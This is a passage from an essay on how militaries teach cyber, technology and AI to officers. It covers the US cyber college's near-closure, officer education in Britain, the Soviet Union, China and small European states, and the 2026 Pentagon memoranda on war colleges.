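The Computer Institute joined the National Defense University in 1981, and in 2017 Congress renamed it the College of Information and Cyberspace. It had two laboratories, one where students practised attacking and defending networks and another that simulated the control systems of power grids, pipelines and water supplies. The college used both to give managers some direct experience rather than to produce technicians. It taught some courses at the top-secret level and took students from all the services, other government departments and foreign countries. Its part-time master's programme peaked at 1,400 students in 2017, most of whom were not included in counts of full-time war college classes.

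In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper began looking for savings across the Pentagon. His office asked the university a series of questions, including how much closing it altogether would save. The university eventually sent an estimate for closing two of its five colleges, including the cyber college, and moving their teaching into the other three. The plan would have turned cyber into two sets of electives and spread the cyber college's teachers around the university.

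Esper's team never formally ordered the college to close, but it adjusted the university's budget as though the closure would happen, which caused much of the damage. The Record reports that the college stopped admitting part-time students, whose numbers fell from over a thousand to a few hundred. A hiring freeze that had begun in about 2018 continued. The State Department, which had sent people to one of the college's leadership programmes, assumed the college would close and made other arrangements. Some teachers retired early and others left for companies. Those who left included Gary Brown, Cyber Command's first senior legal counsel, who would have been difficult to replace. People at the college still disagree about whether the university's leaders pushed for the closure or merely did what Esper's office wanted.

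Members of both parties in Congress objected. FedScoop's *College of Information and Cyberspace* quotes a letter in which senators feared that closing the college "sends the wrong message to our warfighters and to our adversaries". In June 2020 Representative Jim Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee on cyber, threatened the university's funding at an online event organised by the college. Within days the university's president announced a pause. The following January, Congress wrote the threat into law, barring the university from spending more than 60% of its budget if the Pentagon closed, reorganised or shrank the college.

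The Pentagon then restored $1.4 million to the university's budget for the 2021 fiscal year and $5 million for the next. A government working group concluded that there was demand for the college's degrees and certificates. Brown came back after colleagues sent him the text of the law. But the full-time course graduated only 49 students in August 2021, and its leaders hoped to add 10 to 15 the next year. Congress protected the college in less than a year, but rebuilding the faculty and the part-time programme was bound to take longer.

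### The Solarium proposal

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, named after Eisenhower's 1953 exercise at the National War College, to review national cyber strategy. In March 2020 the commission called for lasting faculty posts in cyber strategy at these colleges and at the services' other schools, with holders who would both teach and do research. A permanent professor could keep developing a course after the officers on the faculty left.

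Borghard, Montgomery and Valeriano, who had all worked for the commission, soon argued that professors would not be enough. The services also needed standard programmes, they said, because otherwise a new commandant or a budget cut could easily undo the work. They proposed that Congress order a study of cyber education and add cyber and information operations to the subjects required by law in joint courses. They pointed out that Congress had recently added contract support for operations to the same list. They also wanted common standards in the chairman's policy on officer education, partly because the chairman can revise it more easily than Congress can amend a law.

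Congress adopted the idea of a study in the defence act for the 2022 fiscal year, which required the Pentagon to assess whether its senior schools had the right cyber curriculum and were the right places to teach it. It is harder to tell how many professorships followed. In *Accelerating Cyber Leader Development*, Rodriguez (2024) was still asking each service war college to appoint a cyber lead. He called this "establishing (or reestablishing)" the post, which suggests that some schools once had a cyber lead and let the post lapse.

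A single appointment gave the Army War College clearly more cyber teaching than Spidalieri had found in 2013. By June 2022 it had hired Kathleen Moore, a data scientist who had directed a cyber intelligence certificate at James Madison University. *Cyber issues highlighted in USAWC education* (Goulette, 2022) reports that she taught courses on making decisions with data and on personal cyber defence, and helped teach one on forecasting. A student on the personal defence course said that the threats it covered could affect anyone, and that he shared what he learned with people close to him. Such lessons are useful to everyone, but a future corps commander also needs to know how to plan an operation that depends on access to an enemy network. The college said it covered cyber crises and planning in its other courses, exercises and wargames, though Goulette, writing for the Army, gives no hours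 for them.

### One college or every course?

General Keith Alexander, who led Cyber Command in 2013, wanted cyber taught throughout the existing war college courses and thought there might eventually be a separate war college for it. Spidalieri also wanted it in the existing courses but opposed a new college, because it would treat cyberspace as a separate domain even though forces on land, at sea and in the air all depend on it. She quoted Chris Demchak of the Naval War College, who said no ship's captain would admit to knowing nothing about the ocean and hiring somebody else to drive.

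The best argument for teaching cyber across the staff and war colleges is that a single college reaches few people. In 2021 the Pentagon had over 700 posts labelled "executive cyber leader", not counting most of the Army's. If we assume people hold these posts for three years, about 230 become vacant each year, while the cyber college's full-time course had just graduated 49 students. The comparison is rough because some of the posts are for civilians, one person may hold several in a career, and the college also teaches part-time students. It also leaves out commanders who will never hold a cyber post but will rely on networks.

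After the working group asked for a further study, Quentin Hodgson and colleagues at RAND examined the college and the Pentagon's wider teaching on cyber and information, and made a more careful estimate. Rodriguez reports that they found the Pentagon was meeting about 62% of the yearly military demand for senior joint education in the field, so many officers in cyber and information posts would probably get only a general course. RAND recommended expanding this education to the service war colleges, with the cyber college as a "center of excellence" to help them with courses and research.

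But schools that spread cyber across their courses can easily teach too little of it. One lecture in each core course is probably enough to persuade students that cyber matters, but not enough for them to work through a plan that depends on access, permission and timing. Borghard and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to concentrate its limited teaching talent, because superficial courses would do students "a disservice". A specialist college can also offer laboratories and top-secret classes that would be hard to reproduce everywhere. Senior officials have praised its graduates, and Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, the Joint Staff's chief information officer, told senators in 2021 that he had hired many of them and actively looked for more. His testimony is encouraging, but it mostly concerns people working in information technology and cyber, and it doesn't show whether the college produces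 better commanders.

Concentrating cyber teaching in one college also makes it easier to cut, since a budget office can remove the whole college with one decision. The episode of 2019 to 2021 is usually cited as evidence of this, but the college was also easy to defend because it had a name, graduates in senior posts and supporters in Congress. The Army War College's two electives seem to have disappeared without comparable opposition. A lecture inside a core course is even less visible, and a new course director can replace it without asking anyone outside the school.

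The 2024 call for cyber tracks looks like a compromise. Rodriguez wanted each service war college to offer a group of students seven areas of study, including cyber law, national strategy, international problems and campaigning in cyberspace. These students would write their research papers on cyber and advise classmates during wargames. He said the colleges already had similar tracks in subjects such as space and maritime operations, and he didn't want to remove anything from the crowded core. Students would still have to give up something, most likely other electives. In 2022 he had thought that only the Air War College had the resources to start, though he was a student there at the time.

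His track would mostly take people from cyber, information, space, acquisition and information technology, so it would repeat the specialist college on a smaller scale at several schools rather than teach cyber to everyone. The advice in wargames might be the most valuable part for the other students, because they would have to decide whether to wait for a cyber effect or attack without it. The Air War College had parts of this in place in 2013, when it put a cyber officer in every seminar group.

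On the evidence so far, the schools need both approaches, for different students. People who will lead cyber organisations need a long course with expert teachers, and there are too few experts to staff one at every college. Future commanders need less depth, but they should get it through compulsory planning exercises. Marine Corps University's rebuilt staff course moves towards this. RAND's plan could support it if the cyber college supplied cases and exercises as well as graduates. Comparing how officers from the two kinds of course handle the same cyber problem would test the courses better than counting lectures, but nobody has done this yet.

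The cyber college has survived. It published a catalogue for 2025–26 (National Defense University, *Academic Catalog AY 2025*) and remained one of the university's colleges when a sixth, the National Intelligence College, joined in July 2026 (National Defense University, 2026). When Rodriguez published his second article in early 2024, the Army, Navy and Air Force war colleges still had no dedicated cyber track. Many people need some of this education. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) counted almost 440 organisations conducting cyberspace operations, with about 61,000 military and civilian staff and more than 9,500 contractors. A workshop for a 2026 Joint Staff study, NSI's *DOW Future Cyber Workforce Forecasting Gap Analysis* (2026), concluded that an unprepared workforce was a greater national weakness than technology.

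The schools are reportedly expanding four subjects under Hegseth's overhaul, and cyber is not one of them. They may cover it under joint warfare, which is on the list. But artificial intelligence is on the list too, and the few teachers who understand networks and data will likely be among the first asked to teach it.

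## How have militaries outside the United States done it?

Militaries in other countries have faced the same shortage of class time and teachers, but they organize their schools differently from the United States. Britain educates its staff officers at one joint academy and buys much of the teaching from universities. The Soviet Union had separate schools for most branches of its forces, and China still has a similar system. Smaller European forces rely on generalists, and some share a college.

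The evidence is uneven too. Britain mostly publishes official announcements about its current courses, and researchers study Chinese schools through state media and satellite images. The Soviet sources from the 1960s are more candid than either, because generals were complaining to each other in a secret journal that the CIA obtained and translated.

### Britain

*Prophets of Nuclear Land Combat* (Moody, 2018) describes a rich literature on atomic land war that British officers wrote for the service journals in the 1950s. They saw that massed troops would suffer most, so an army needed a way to exploit its own nuclear strikes without exposing itself to the enemy's. Many reimagined a Second World War campaign with atomic weapons. Leavenworth and its civilian analysts had done a similar exercise in 1949. Journal articles needed no research contract, so many more people could contribute, but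 the conclusions depended heavily on what each writer assumed about the weapons.

The National Army Museum's *Preparing for Nuclear War in the British Army* introduces Moody's research on how the Army's Staff College at Camberley taught nuclear war, a subject on which it had few existing ideas to draw. His later book concludes that the Army was able to adapt its ideas but avoided some of the more uncomfortable facts about nuclear war. Less is publicly available about Camberley's timetable than about Leavenworth's, so it is hard to compare how many hours each college spent on the subject.

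Britain taught the science separately, at the Royal Military College of Science at Shrivenham. During the Cold War, the Army sent many officers selected for the staff college at Camberley to Shrivenham first to study science and weapons technology. Those heading for technical staff posts stayed longest. This gave future staff officers some scientific education before they studied operations, whereas the US Navy mostly sent different officers to Monterey and Newport.

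In 1997 a Joint Services Command and Staff College replaced the separate Army, Navy and Air Force staff colleges, and in 2000 it moved next to Shrivenham. In 2002 the Defence Academy brought together the joint college, the science college and five other bodies. Times Higher Education's *Military redeploys intellectual might* reported at the time that Shrivenham would stop teaching undergraduates and that the forces would come to prefer an initial course followed by short specialist modules, some of them taught at a distance. Short modules are easier to update and to fit into a career, but they give an officer less time to learn the underlying science. A college set up in 2021 is now responsible for the technical side, according to the Defence Academy's *Defence College for Military Capability Integration*.

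Britain has two main courses for majors and their equivalents. All Army and Royal Marine majors must take a 26-week course, usually at about 33, according to King's College London's *Military education*. Only invited officers take the 11-month Advanced Command and Staff Course, where they can study for a master's degree in defence innovation, according to the Defence Academy's *Joint Services Command and Staff College*. Britain could therefore teach a new subject to every Army major by adding it to the 26-week course.

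The Defence Academy's main announcement about AI came in November 2025, when it said it had redesigned the Advanced Command and Staff Course, which is for invited officers, and that AI was "now woven throughout the curriculum" (Defence Academy, 2025). Students consider how AI affects operations and how they may use it in their own essays. King's College London, which provides the civilian teachers, hired four more lecturers and wrote a single exercise scenario for all the joint college's courses. A shared scenario could help in teaching AI, because students could meet the same system at several stages of their careers. But the Academy did not say how many hours the course spends on AI or report any results, and a subject spread through a course is hard for an outsider to measure, as Spidalieri found with cyber.

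The Higher Command and Staff Course, which prepares future brigadiers, major generals and their equivalents, held its first seminar on technology, innovation and AI in March 2026, according to the Defence Academy's *Minister backs innovation at technology and AI seminar* (2026). Hadean, a British AI and simulation company, hosted the event. The sessions covered military uses of AI, defence policy, new ways to fund technology, and how to get innovations into use. The seminar lasted two days, about 2% of the working days in a course that runs for 17 weeks, according to the Defence Academy's *Higher Command and Staff Course*. Two days is enough for a survey but probably too short for students to practise questioning a system's advice, though they may well have discussed AI at other times.

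Buying teaching from universities makes it easier to add expertise quickly, as the hiring of the four new lecturers suggests, but it also makes the teaching depend on a contract. In August 2026 the Defence Academy (2026) extended its agreements with King's and with Cranfield University, which teaches technology and engineering, until 2031. Before then it will hold an open competition for the next contracts. If another university wins, the Academy could lose people who have spent years learning what officers need. Even so, Britain is keeping civilian academics at the centre of its staff course, while the Pentagon is reducing job security for its own.

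### A school for every branch

The Soviet Union relied much less on outsiders. In *The Soviet Higher Military Educational System*, a study for the Pentagon, Cross (1982) counted 176 higher military schools, academies and courses. No complete Soviet list existed, so counts varied, and other researchers had found between 136 and 169. With few exceptions, each school belonged to a single service or branch. The government founded eight of them in the 1950s and 51 in the 1960s, as missiles, air defence and electronics created new specialisms. A new subject could therefore get its own school and staff without taking hours from existing courses.

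That didn't help commanders, who attended other academies. Three officers described the problem in a 1962 article, *Certain Problems of Higher Military Education* (Sinitsa and Konoplyanik, 1978), which the CIA later translated. (Citations of these Soviet works use the translation dates.) Schools kept adding subjects without lengthening courses, so students had less time for their own specialty. The officers wanted to reserve at least half of all teaching hours for it. They also complained that departments repeated each other's material and that some students took theoretical mechanics before the mathematics it required.

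By 1962 the navy, the air defence forces and several other branches had gone further and stopped training officers purely for command. Their schools turned command faculties into "command-engineering" ones, so that future commanders would also qualify as engineers. Engineering students spent 20 to 30 weeks in industry. A commander trained as an engineer should be less likely to accept a bad technical argument from a specialist. But engineering takes years to learn, and some teachers of tactics had too little experience with troops. Instructors disliked going back to units, partly because the time did not count towards their service record.

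The Frunze Academy in Moscow, roughly the Soviet army's staff college, had to prepare commanders to use every kind of weapon. The CIA's *The New Program of Instruction at the Academy i/n M. V. Frunze* (1978), by General V. Petrenko, describes a new curriculum for the 1965–66 academic year. The academy had radically revised its textbooks on operations and tactics three times since 1958 and was still falling behind. In 1964 the defence minister complained that it spent too long on ground forces. The new curriculum therefore had students begin with strategy and the effects of the first nuclear strikes before studying tactics.

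The Frunze academy had also overcorrected. Petrenko admitted that it had "consigned to oblivion" war without nuclear weapons and had no standard textbooks on the subject. Leavenworth had made a similar mistake in 1957 but soon began to correct it. Frunze's new programme restored some teaching on conventional war, though it still trained students mainly for nuclear war.

### Mathematics for Soviet commanders

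In the early 1950s Soviet ideologists condemned cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudo-science. Mathematicians and military engineers made it respectable again from 1955, and operations research gained acceptance with it. By the 1960s the armed forces wanted computers to direct air defences and missiles, but few commanders had learned the mathematics. *Methods of Scientific Research in Military Affairs* (Kurochkin, 1978), an article that General Kurochkin wrote in 1964, describes what each kind of military school taught.

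| School | Higher mathematics | Operations research |
|---|---|---|
| Schools for new combined-arms officers | 300 hours | None |
| Frunze Academy | None | 28 hours |
| General Staff Academy | None | Short course |
| Armoured Troops Academy (command faculty) and Military Political Academy | Short course | None |

Young officers thus learned mathematics without being taught any military use for it, and majors at Frunze learned about operations research without reviewing the mathematics. Most tactics teachers knew too little about either subject to connect them. Kurochkin proposed a course of 300 to 350 hours for the command academies, more than ten times what Frunze offered. Short courses at two or three academies would first train up to 1,000 people in a year, including teachers. The army had introduced missiles the same way. In 1965 Frunze made computers and cybernetics a separate subject,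 in which students would prepare data for a computer and use the results. Petrenko doesn't say how many hours the subject got.

Kurochkin supported his case by telling readers that students at American military schools acquired a good knowledge of operations research, though Story soon described wardrooms where officers sneered at the term. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Soviet OR* (2017), some Western specialists in the late 1980s likewise thought Soviet operations research was particularly advanced, partly because Frunze professors had published textbooks on it. Each side could see the other's books and institutes much more easily than what its ordinary officers had learned.

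The General Staff Academy, which educated the most senior officers, taught them what computers could contribute. CIA's *Principles of the Automation and Mechanization of Troop Control* (1976) is a translation of a 1968 lecture by General Anureyev and Colonel Khabarov. They began with a simple condition:

time to decide + time to act ≤ time before the information is useless

"Time to decide" covers collecting information, choosing what to do and sending the orders. The lecturers applied this to a retaliatory missile strike. Their figures imply that radar would leave about 15 minutes to respond to an American Polaris missile. A newer Soviet missile took 3 minutes to launch, which left 12 minutes for the decision. An older type took 20 minutes, so it would launch five minutes too late even if the decision took no time. Warning from space would add five minutes, which still left no time to decide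 if the older missile was used. A general who understood this could see that faster computers at headquarters would help with the newer missile but not with the older one.

The lecturers also introduced game theory, probability and other methods, and insisted that a computer did not replace the commander, whose decision was "always something more than the simple total of calculations". In a two-year trial in the Leningrad Military District, machines solved routine problems about three times as fast as people did, but most of this work was accounting and planning, a narrower use than the lecturers hoped for. They also warned that typing in large amounts of information took too long during exercises.

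### Why officers wrote Soviet doctrine

Soviet officers developed most of their country's nuclear strategy themselves, whereas civilians did much of this work in the United States. Soviet military academies had a duty to develop military theory as well as teach it. *Research War Games* (Semenov, 1977) describes two long games that the General Staff Academy used for this purpose between 1963 and 1965. Players spent more than six months of the first game on an offensive with nuclear weapons and two months on an offensive without them. The second game lasted seven months and covered a whole theatre of war.

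Each academy department played the role of the headquarters it taught about, so the rocket department planned rocket strikes and the intelligence department assessed enemy losses. Once or twice a month the whole academy met to argue over the decisions. The teachers were also the players and researchers, so they could teach new findings while the game was still going on. Davidson had wanted a similar link between research and teaching at Leavenworth, but he had far less time before his superiors chose a new division.

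Secrecy probably strengthened the officers' control over doctrine. The secret edition of *Military Thought*, the journal in which Semenov and the others wrote, went only to division commanders and above. Few civilians could have challenged the calculations without seeing the data. Semenov admitted that the games needed better starting assumptions about the number of warheads, the speed of advance and likely losses. Those assumptions would largely determine who won, and the same institution both made and checked them. The games also overloaded the teachers.

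By 1977, the academy's teaching had moved further from purely nuclear war. That year it prepared 29 top-secret lessons on a large offensive. According to CIA's *Preparation and Reporting of Proposals of the Chief of Rocket Troops* (1980), 19 covered planning, and the other ten followed an offensive that began with conventional weapons and then turned nuclear. Another translation, CIA's *Control of Rocket Troops and Artillery During Preparation and Delivery* (1981), contains a lesson on managing the first nuclear strike. Foreign students also heard some of the academy's teaching. A review of Wardak's *The Voroshilov Lectures* (1989) recounts how an Afghan lieutenant colonel who arrived in 1973 took detailed notes despite strict security. These documents show what the academy meant to teach, but not how well its students learned it.

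Russia merged the Frunze Academy with several other schools in 1998 to form a Combined Arms Academy. Too little reliable public evidence exists about the academy's current courses to judge how much Russian commanders learn about AI.

### China's new schools

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also educates officers mainly by branch, and it has reorganised its schools repeatedly since 2017. In China Brief's *One Step Forward, One Step Back for PLA Military Education*, the Taiwanese scholar Ying Yu Lin describes how the PLA cut its academies from 67 to 43, mostly by making small ones part of larger universities. The PLA wanted to save money, remove generals' posts that encouraged corruption, and tie each school more closely to the service that used its graduates.

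According to the Jamestown Foundation, none of the remaining schools belongs to any of the five theatre commands, the headquarters that would run a war. The services therefore control most of the schooling of officers who will later have to work together. Cadets choose a branch before they enter, so future submariners and surface officers study in different cities and seldom meet. The National Defense University brings officers together later, but Lin expected this to take many years to have an effect in such a large force.

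In 2017 the PLA also ended a programme that recruited officers from civilian universities. Many of these officers had fitted in badly with their units, and some had jobs unrelated to what they had studied. The second problem wasted the expertise the PLA had recruited, and it should have been easier to fix.

The schools for cyber and information forces have changed most recently. In 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare, and divided the work among three new forces. *New academies to boost military training* (Jiang, 2025) reported that China created three institutions in May 2025, including an engineering university in Wuhan for the new Information Support Force. The defence ministry said they would help the PLA adapt to its restructured services (Liu, *China announces three new military academies*).

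According to *The PLA Goes Back to School* (Weiss and Green, 2025), the older Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou kept cryptography and network security, and most of its cyber graduates are expected to join the Cyberspace Force. Its work on keeping battlefield information systems running moved to the new university in Wuhan, which took over campuses from two other institutions. The new university competes with better-paid civilian jobs, and officers sometimes delivered its admission offers in person, with flowers and even a marching band.

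Weiss and Green, who work for a security research company, identified campuses from maps, videos and satellite images, but they warn that details of the teachers and curricula remain unclear. Chinese media reported that the first students at Wuhan watched robot battles and a drone show, which is better evidence of how the university advertises itself than of what it teaches. The arrangement should make it easier to produce specialists, since they can start at 18 and join a force that needs them, but it does less for an infantry officer who may one day command them.

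Chinese sources have questioned whether commanders are ready. Lin cites official military media reports of a shortage of majors, lieutenant colonels and more junior officers who understand joint operations, and of senior staff officers for joint headquarters. PLA newspapers have long complained of "five incapables": commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Some of this criticism is meant to push officers to work harder, so it may be exaggerated. NDU Press (2019), which describes the PLA's decades of difficulty with joint education, acknowledges that the United States has had trouble with it too. These complaints concern command in general, but an officer who can't judge a situation will probably also struggle to recognize when a computer's assessment is wrong.

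### Smaller European forces

A small force can't afford a separate school for every technology. Tikk-Ringas, Kerttunen and Spirito (2014), in *Cyber Security as a Field of Military Education and Study*, note that small countries usually educate officers as generalists, who often have to do jobs up to two levels above their rank. These officers need to know something about cyber because there may be no specialist to ask. The paper's advice is based mainly on its authors' experience designing courses in the Nordic and Baltic countries, the Gulf and the United States.

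They estimated that an officer needed five to six weeks of intensive study on cyber over a career. Because earlier courses had taught so little, students at the joint and senior levels often had to cover weeks of material in a few days or even hours. Many schools taught either technical security or high policy and neglected the level in between, where staff officers plan operations that use cyber. American courses had much the same gap.

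The Baltic Defence College in Estonia, which Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania share, drew up a model curriculum that spreads cyber education across an officer's career. It divided the subject into fundamentals, capabilities, operations and additional topics, and assigned suitable material to each of four career levels. Cadets would learn the technical basics and how to protect their own devices, mid-career officers would plan operations, and senior officers would study strategy and diplomacy. Each course could then build on the one before it. The plan requires countries to coordinate schools that they run separately. Students who missed an early stage would also need help to catch up, so the college suggested tests and readings before the lectures.

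A shared college lets small countries pool scarce experts, but it doesn't give them a common doctrine. In 2014 NATO used "cyber" mainly to mean protecting networks, while American doctrine also included controlling cyberspace as a domain. A teacher in the Baltic states might have students who needed to work with both definitions and whose own country used a third. The paper presents a separate cyber subject as a temporary measure until officers know enough to treat cyber as part of every operation.

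A recent Austrian paper, *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026), starts from that point and argues that officers should learn AI as part of operational planning, which turns a government's strategic aims into coordinated military action. A planner might have to choose between reinforcing an attack, which could exhaust the force too early, and waiting, which could lose the initiative. AI can help analyse such choices, but Hochfellner thinks current training is "not yet systematically designed to develop AI competence". He proposes planning exercises with simulations and compulsory pauses for reflection, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubts about it.

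This suits a small force because it adds AI to exercises that officers already do, without requiring a new school. The exercises still need a realistic AI system and instructors who can spot its poor advice, and a small country may have few of either. Several countries could share them through a joint college, as the Baltic states have done with cyber. Hochfellner's article is a proposal, so the exercises would need a trial to show whether officers who stop to reflect catch more of the AI's mistakes.

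## Who decides what doctrine says and what officers are taught?

Hochfellner can propose planning exercises, but they won't reach students until someone with authority over a syllabus adopts them. In the United States, Congress and the Pentagon decide much of what a course has to include, the services own most of the colleges, and the teachers decide most of what happens in the classroom.

### From Congress to the classroom

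Congress became closely involved in 1986, when the Goldwater-Nichols Act reorganised the American high command. The act required the defence secretary to review the courses at joint schools and made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs responsible for coordinating military education policy. Officers also had to serve in a joint post, with some exceptions, before they could become generals or admirals. Ambitious officers had often avoided joint posts because their own services decided promotions and had little reason to reward time spent elsewhere.

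A House panel under Representative Ike Skelton, a Missouri Democrat, then examined the staff and war colleges and reported in 1989. It recommended two phases of joint education, essay examinations and graded papers, and better military and civilian teachers. The same year, Congress gave the Army and the Air Force more freedom to hire civilian professors. Congress therefore helped build the civilian faculties that Hegseth now wants to reduce.

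The chairman implements the law through an instruction, the *Officer Professional Military Education Policy*, which sets out broad learning areas such as joint planning and the profession of arms. Each school writes its own learning outcomes within those areas, and the Joint Staff reviews them. The services pay for most of the colleges and choose the students and the military teachers. A college's president or commandant, usually a general or admiral who stays for two or three years, divides the timetable among the departments. Faculty then write the lessons and choose the readings.

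Outside inspectors review the colleges. Teams organised by the Joint Staff decide whether a course earns joint credit. The civilian bodies that accredit ordinary universities check whether a military college that awards master's degrees has qualified teachers, sound governance and evidence that students learn. Mackubin Owens, a former Naval War College professor, writes in the Washington Examiner that the colleges started awarding these degrees because officers had come to need one for promotion. Accreditors don't dictate which subjects a college teaches, but a college that lost its accreditation could no longer offer a recognised degree, so it has good reason to protect what accreditors care about, including academic freedom.

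The order to teach strategic deterrence passed down this chain after 2019. The chairman put deterrence on a list of special topics, which the Joint Staff compiles from suggestions by commands, services and schools. Most colleges then followed similar steps. They looked for lessons that already touched on deterrence, and if there was a gap, a course director had to find room, perhaps half of a two-hour seminar on the Cold War. A lesson author picked a reading, and each seminar teacher decided how much of the discussion to spend on it. Nobody in the chain had to set a minimum number of hours, which may help explain why so few core courses later listed deterrence among their aims.

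Doctrine has its own chain of approval, in which the chairman approves joint doctrine and each service writes the rest. The Army writes much of its doctrine at Fort Leavenworth, where the staff college is now part of Army University. Small Wars Journal's *Driving PME Modernization* (2025) says the college evolved "alongside" the Army's doctrine, which leaves open whether the teachers or the doctrine writers lead. Each group has led at different times. In 1976 General William DePuy, who ran the Army's training and doctrine command, produced the Army's main manual with a small group of officers and largely bypassed the college. Many officers disliked the manual's emphasis on defence, and DePuy's successor, General Donn Starry, gave the revision to instructors at Leavenworth. Their 1982 manual set out AirLand Battle, which combined fighting at the front with strikes deep behind it.

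Owens calls AirLand Battle a true doctrinal revolution and credits it to young officers at the college. These officers could learn from five years of argument about DePuy's manual, an advantage over McGarr's staff, who had taught untested ideas in a hurry. Huba Wass de Czege, one of the doctrine's writers, then founded an extra year of study at Leavenworth for selected majors. Its graduates went on to planning posts in divisions and corps.

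### Why armed forces change how they fight

Military schools change when warfare changes, according to Tracy and Jensen, who use Napoleonic warfare as an example. Scholars of military innovation disagree about who causes the schools to change.

Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He argued that armed forces tend to keep doing what they know, because change brings uncertainty and threatens careers. Politicians mostly leave them alone until a foreign threat grows, then intervene, often with help from dissenting officers who have the technical knowledge that politicians lack. Posen's best-known example is the Royal Air Force, whose leaders preferred bombers until ministers, alarmed by Germany, put more money into fighters. However, the service's own officers had been building a radar-based air defence for some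 time before that decision, which weakens the example.

Stephen Rosen thought politicians and dissenters had less influence in peacetime, because officers respond to whatever gets them promoted. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argued that change succeeds when respected senior officers work out a new way of fighting and create a promotion path for younger officers who practise it. Rosen would expect this to take perhaps twenty years, since the younger officers have to reach senior rank. In the US Navy, for example, Rear Admiral William Moffett made sure that pilots could rise to command. But politicians contributed here too, because Congress had to pass the 1926 law that reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers qualified in aviation.

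Other scholars explain doctrine by a service's culture, meaning what it believes about itself. In *Imagining War* (1997), Elizabeth Kier studied the French army after parliament cut conscription to one year in 1928. French officers adopted a defensive doctrine because they were convinced that short-service soldiers could not carry out an offensive. Officers with different beliefs might have chosen another doctrine. Culture is the hardest explanation to test because a historian can usually find some belief that matches whatever a service did.

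These scholars were explaining doctrine, so applying their ideas to a syllabus takes some inference. If Posen is right, a new subject should enter the syllabus suddenly, when political leaders order it after a foreign shock, and lose teaching hours when the threat recedes. If Rosen is right, it should enter slowly and become secure only when officers who know it start winning promotion. If culture matters most, schools should respond differently to the same order, welcoming subjects that suit their service's idea of war and leaving the others to specialists.

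| Case | Posen: politicians and threats | Rosen: promotion paths | Service culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic tactics at Leavenworth | Partial fit. Eisenhower's cuts put pressure on the Army, but generals chose the new division. | Poor fit. The subject spread without a new path to high command. | Partial fit. Instructors first fitted the bomb into existing tactics. |
| Nuclear strategy at the war colleges | Good fit. Teaching shrank after the Cold War and revived with the Russian threat. | Good fit in the Air Force, where Strategic Air Command's end removed a path to high rank. | Good fit. Air University teaches deterrence in more of its core courses than most schools. |
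| Operations research | Partial fit. McNamara raised demand, but the Monterey course began ten years before he took office. | Good fit. Turner led the Navy's analysis division before he changed the course at Newport. | Poor fit. Many naval officers sneered at a subject their own service had taught early. |
| Cyber | Partial fit. Congress rescued the cyber college, but a defence secretary had endangered it. | Partial fit. The Army's cyber branch created careers for specialists, not for other commanders. | Unclear. Schools differed widely, but their scores don't reveal why. |
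| Soviet academies in the 1960s | Poor fit. Officers did most of the rewriting. | Partial fit. Several branches required future commanders to qualify as engineers. | Good fit. The academies saw developing military theory as their own duty. |

No explanation fits every case. Posen's best predicts when someone will order the schools to teach a subject, and Rosen's best predicts whether officers will take it seriously and whether it will last. Goldwater-Nichols worked partly because politicians imposed joint education, as Posen's explanation suggests, and the promotion rule gave officers a reason to want it, as Rosen's does.

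Rivalry between the services explains the Pentomic division better than any of the three explanations above, because Taylor was defending the Army's share of the budget. In a 2006 review of the field, Adam Grissom pointed out that the main theories all describe change as starting at the top, although many innovations begin with junior people. The plan that McGarr adopted at Leavenworth came from two majors, but they needed a general to impose it.

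### The memoranda of February and March

Pentagon leaders initiated the American reforms of 2026. Hegseth had already ordered a 60-day review of curricula and standards at military schools in 2025, according to the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). He next targeted the civilian universities where some officers study.

On 6 February 2026 Hegseth ended all graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificate programmes at Harvard for active-duty personnel, starting in the 2026–27 academic year. Those already enrolled could finish. He wrote in the Department of War's *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education* (2026) that the faculty was biased against the military and that the university had troubling partnerships with foreign adversaries. He also ordered a quick review of graduate programmes at other Ivy League universities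 and similar institutions, to compare their value for money with that of public universities and the military's own master's courses.

Three weeks later he cancelled 93 fellowships at 22 institutions, where senior officers could have spent the year instead of attending a war college. The cancelled places listed in the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) include 21 at Harvard, 15 at seven research institutes in Washington, and 11 in a Johns Hopkins programme that the Space Force used instead of running its own war college. Another twelve, about 13% of the total, were at two universities known for technology, seven at MIT and five at Carnegie Mellon. The list doesn't give the officers' subjects, and some of these twelve may have been studying foreign policy, but each would have spent a year near people who build AI, shortly before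 taking a senior post.

The memorandum also names 21 possible replacements, among them Virginia Tech, the University of Michigan, Liberty University, Hillsdale College and three of the government's own regional centres. Several have strong engineering departments, but technical expertise is not one of the criteria. A partner must offer a graduate programme in national security, international affairs or public policy, have few ties to adversaries, show "intellectual freedom", and have made few public statements opposing the Department. The last two conditions are hard to reconcile, because academics with intellectual freedom will sometimes criticise the Department in public.

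Parnell (2026), in *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell*, presented both decisions as ways to spend taxpayers' money well. He said the cancelled programmes diminished critical thinking, had significant involvement with adversaries, or did not provide a rigorous education "grounded in realism".

On 12 March, in the Department of War's *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Our Senior Service Colleges* (2026), Hegseth told the under secretary for personnel and readiness to set up a task force and review the war colleges' faculty and curricula within 90 days. The task force was to look for deficiencies in standards and check that courses matched the National Defense Strategy. Hegseth wanted courses focused on national security, strategy and history, and free of the "toxic ideologies" he saw in civilian schools. Neither this memorandum nor the two from February mentions artificial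 intelligence.

### The order of 9 November

In September, Hegseth stopped appointing civilians to tenured posts at the military academies (ABC News, *Military academies won't give tenure to civilian faculty, Hegseth says*, 2026). He argued that tenure could contribute to "academic stagnation" (Oliverio, *Hegseth halts tenure appointments for civilian faculty at military academies*, 2026). An earlier draft memorandum went further and proposed a "line-by-line" review of courses, according to CBS News' *Pentagon weighs eliminating civilian tenure at military academies and reviewing all curriculum*.

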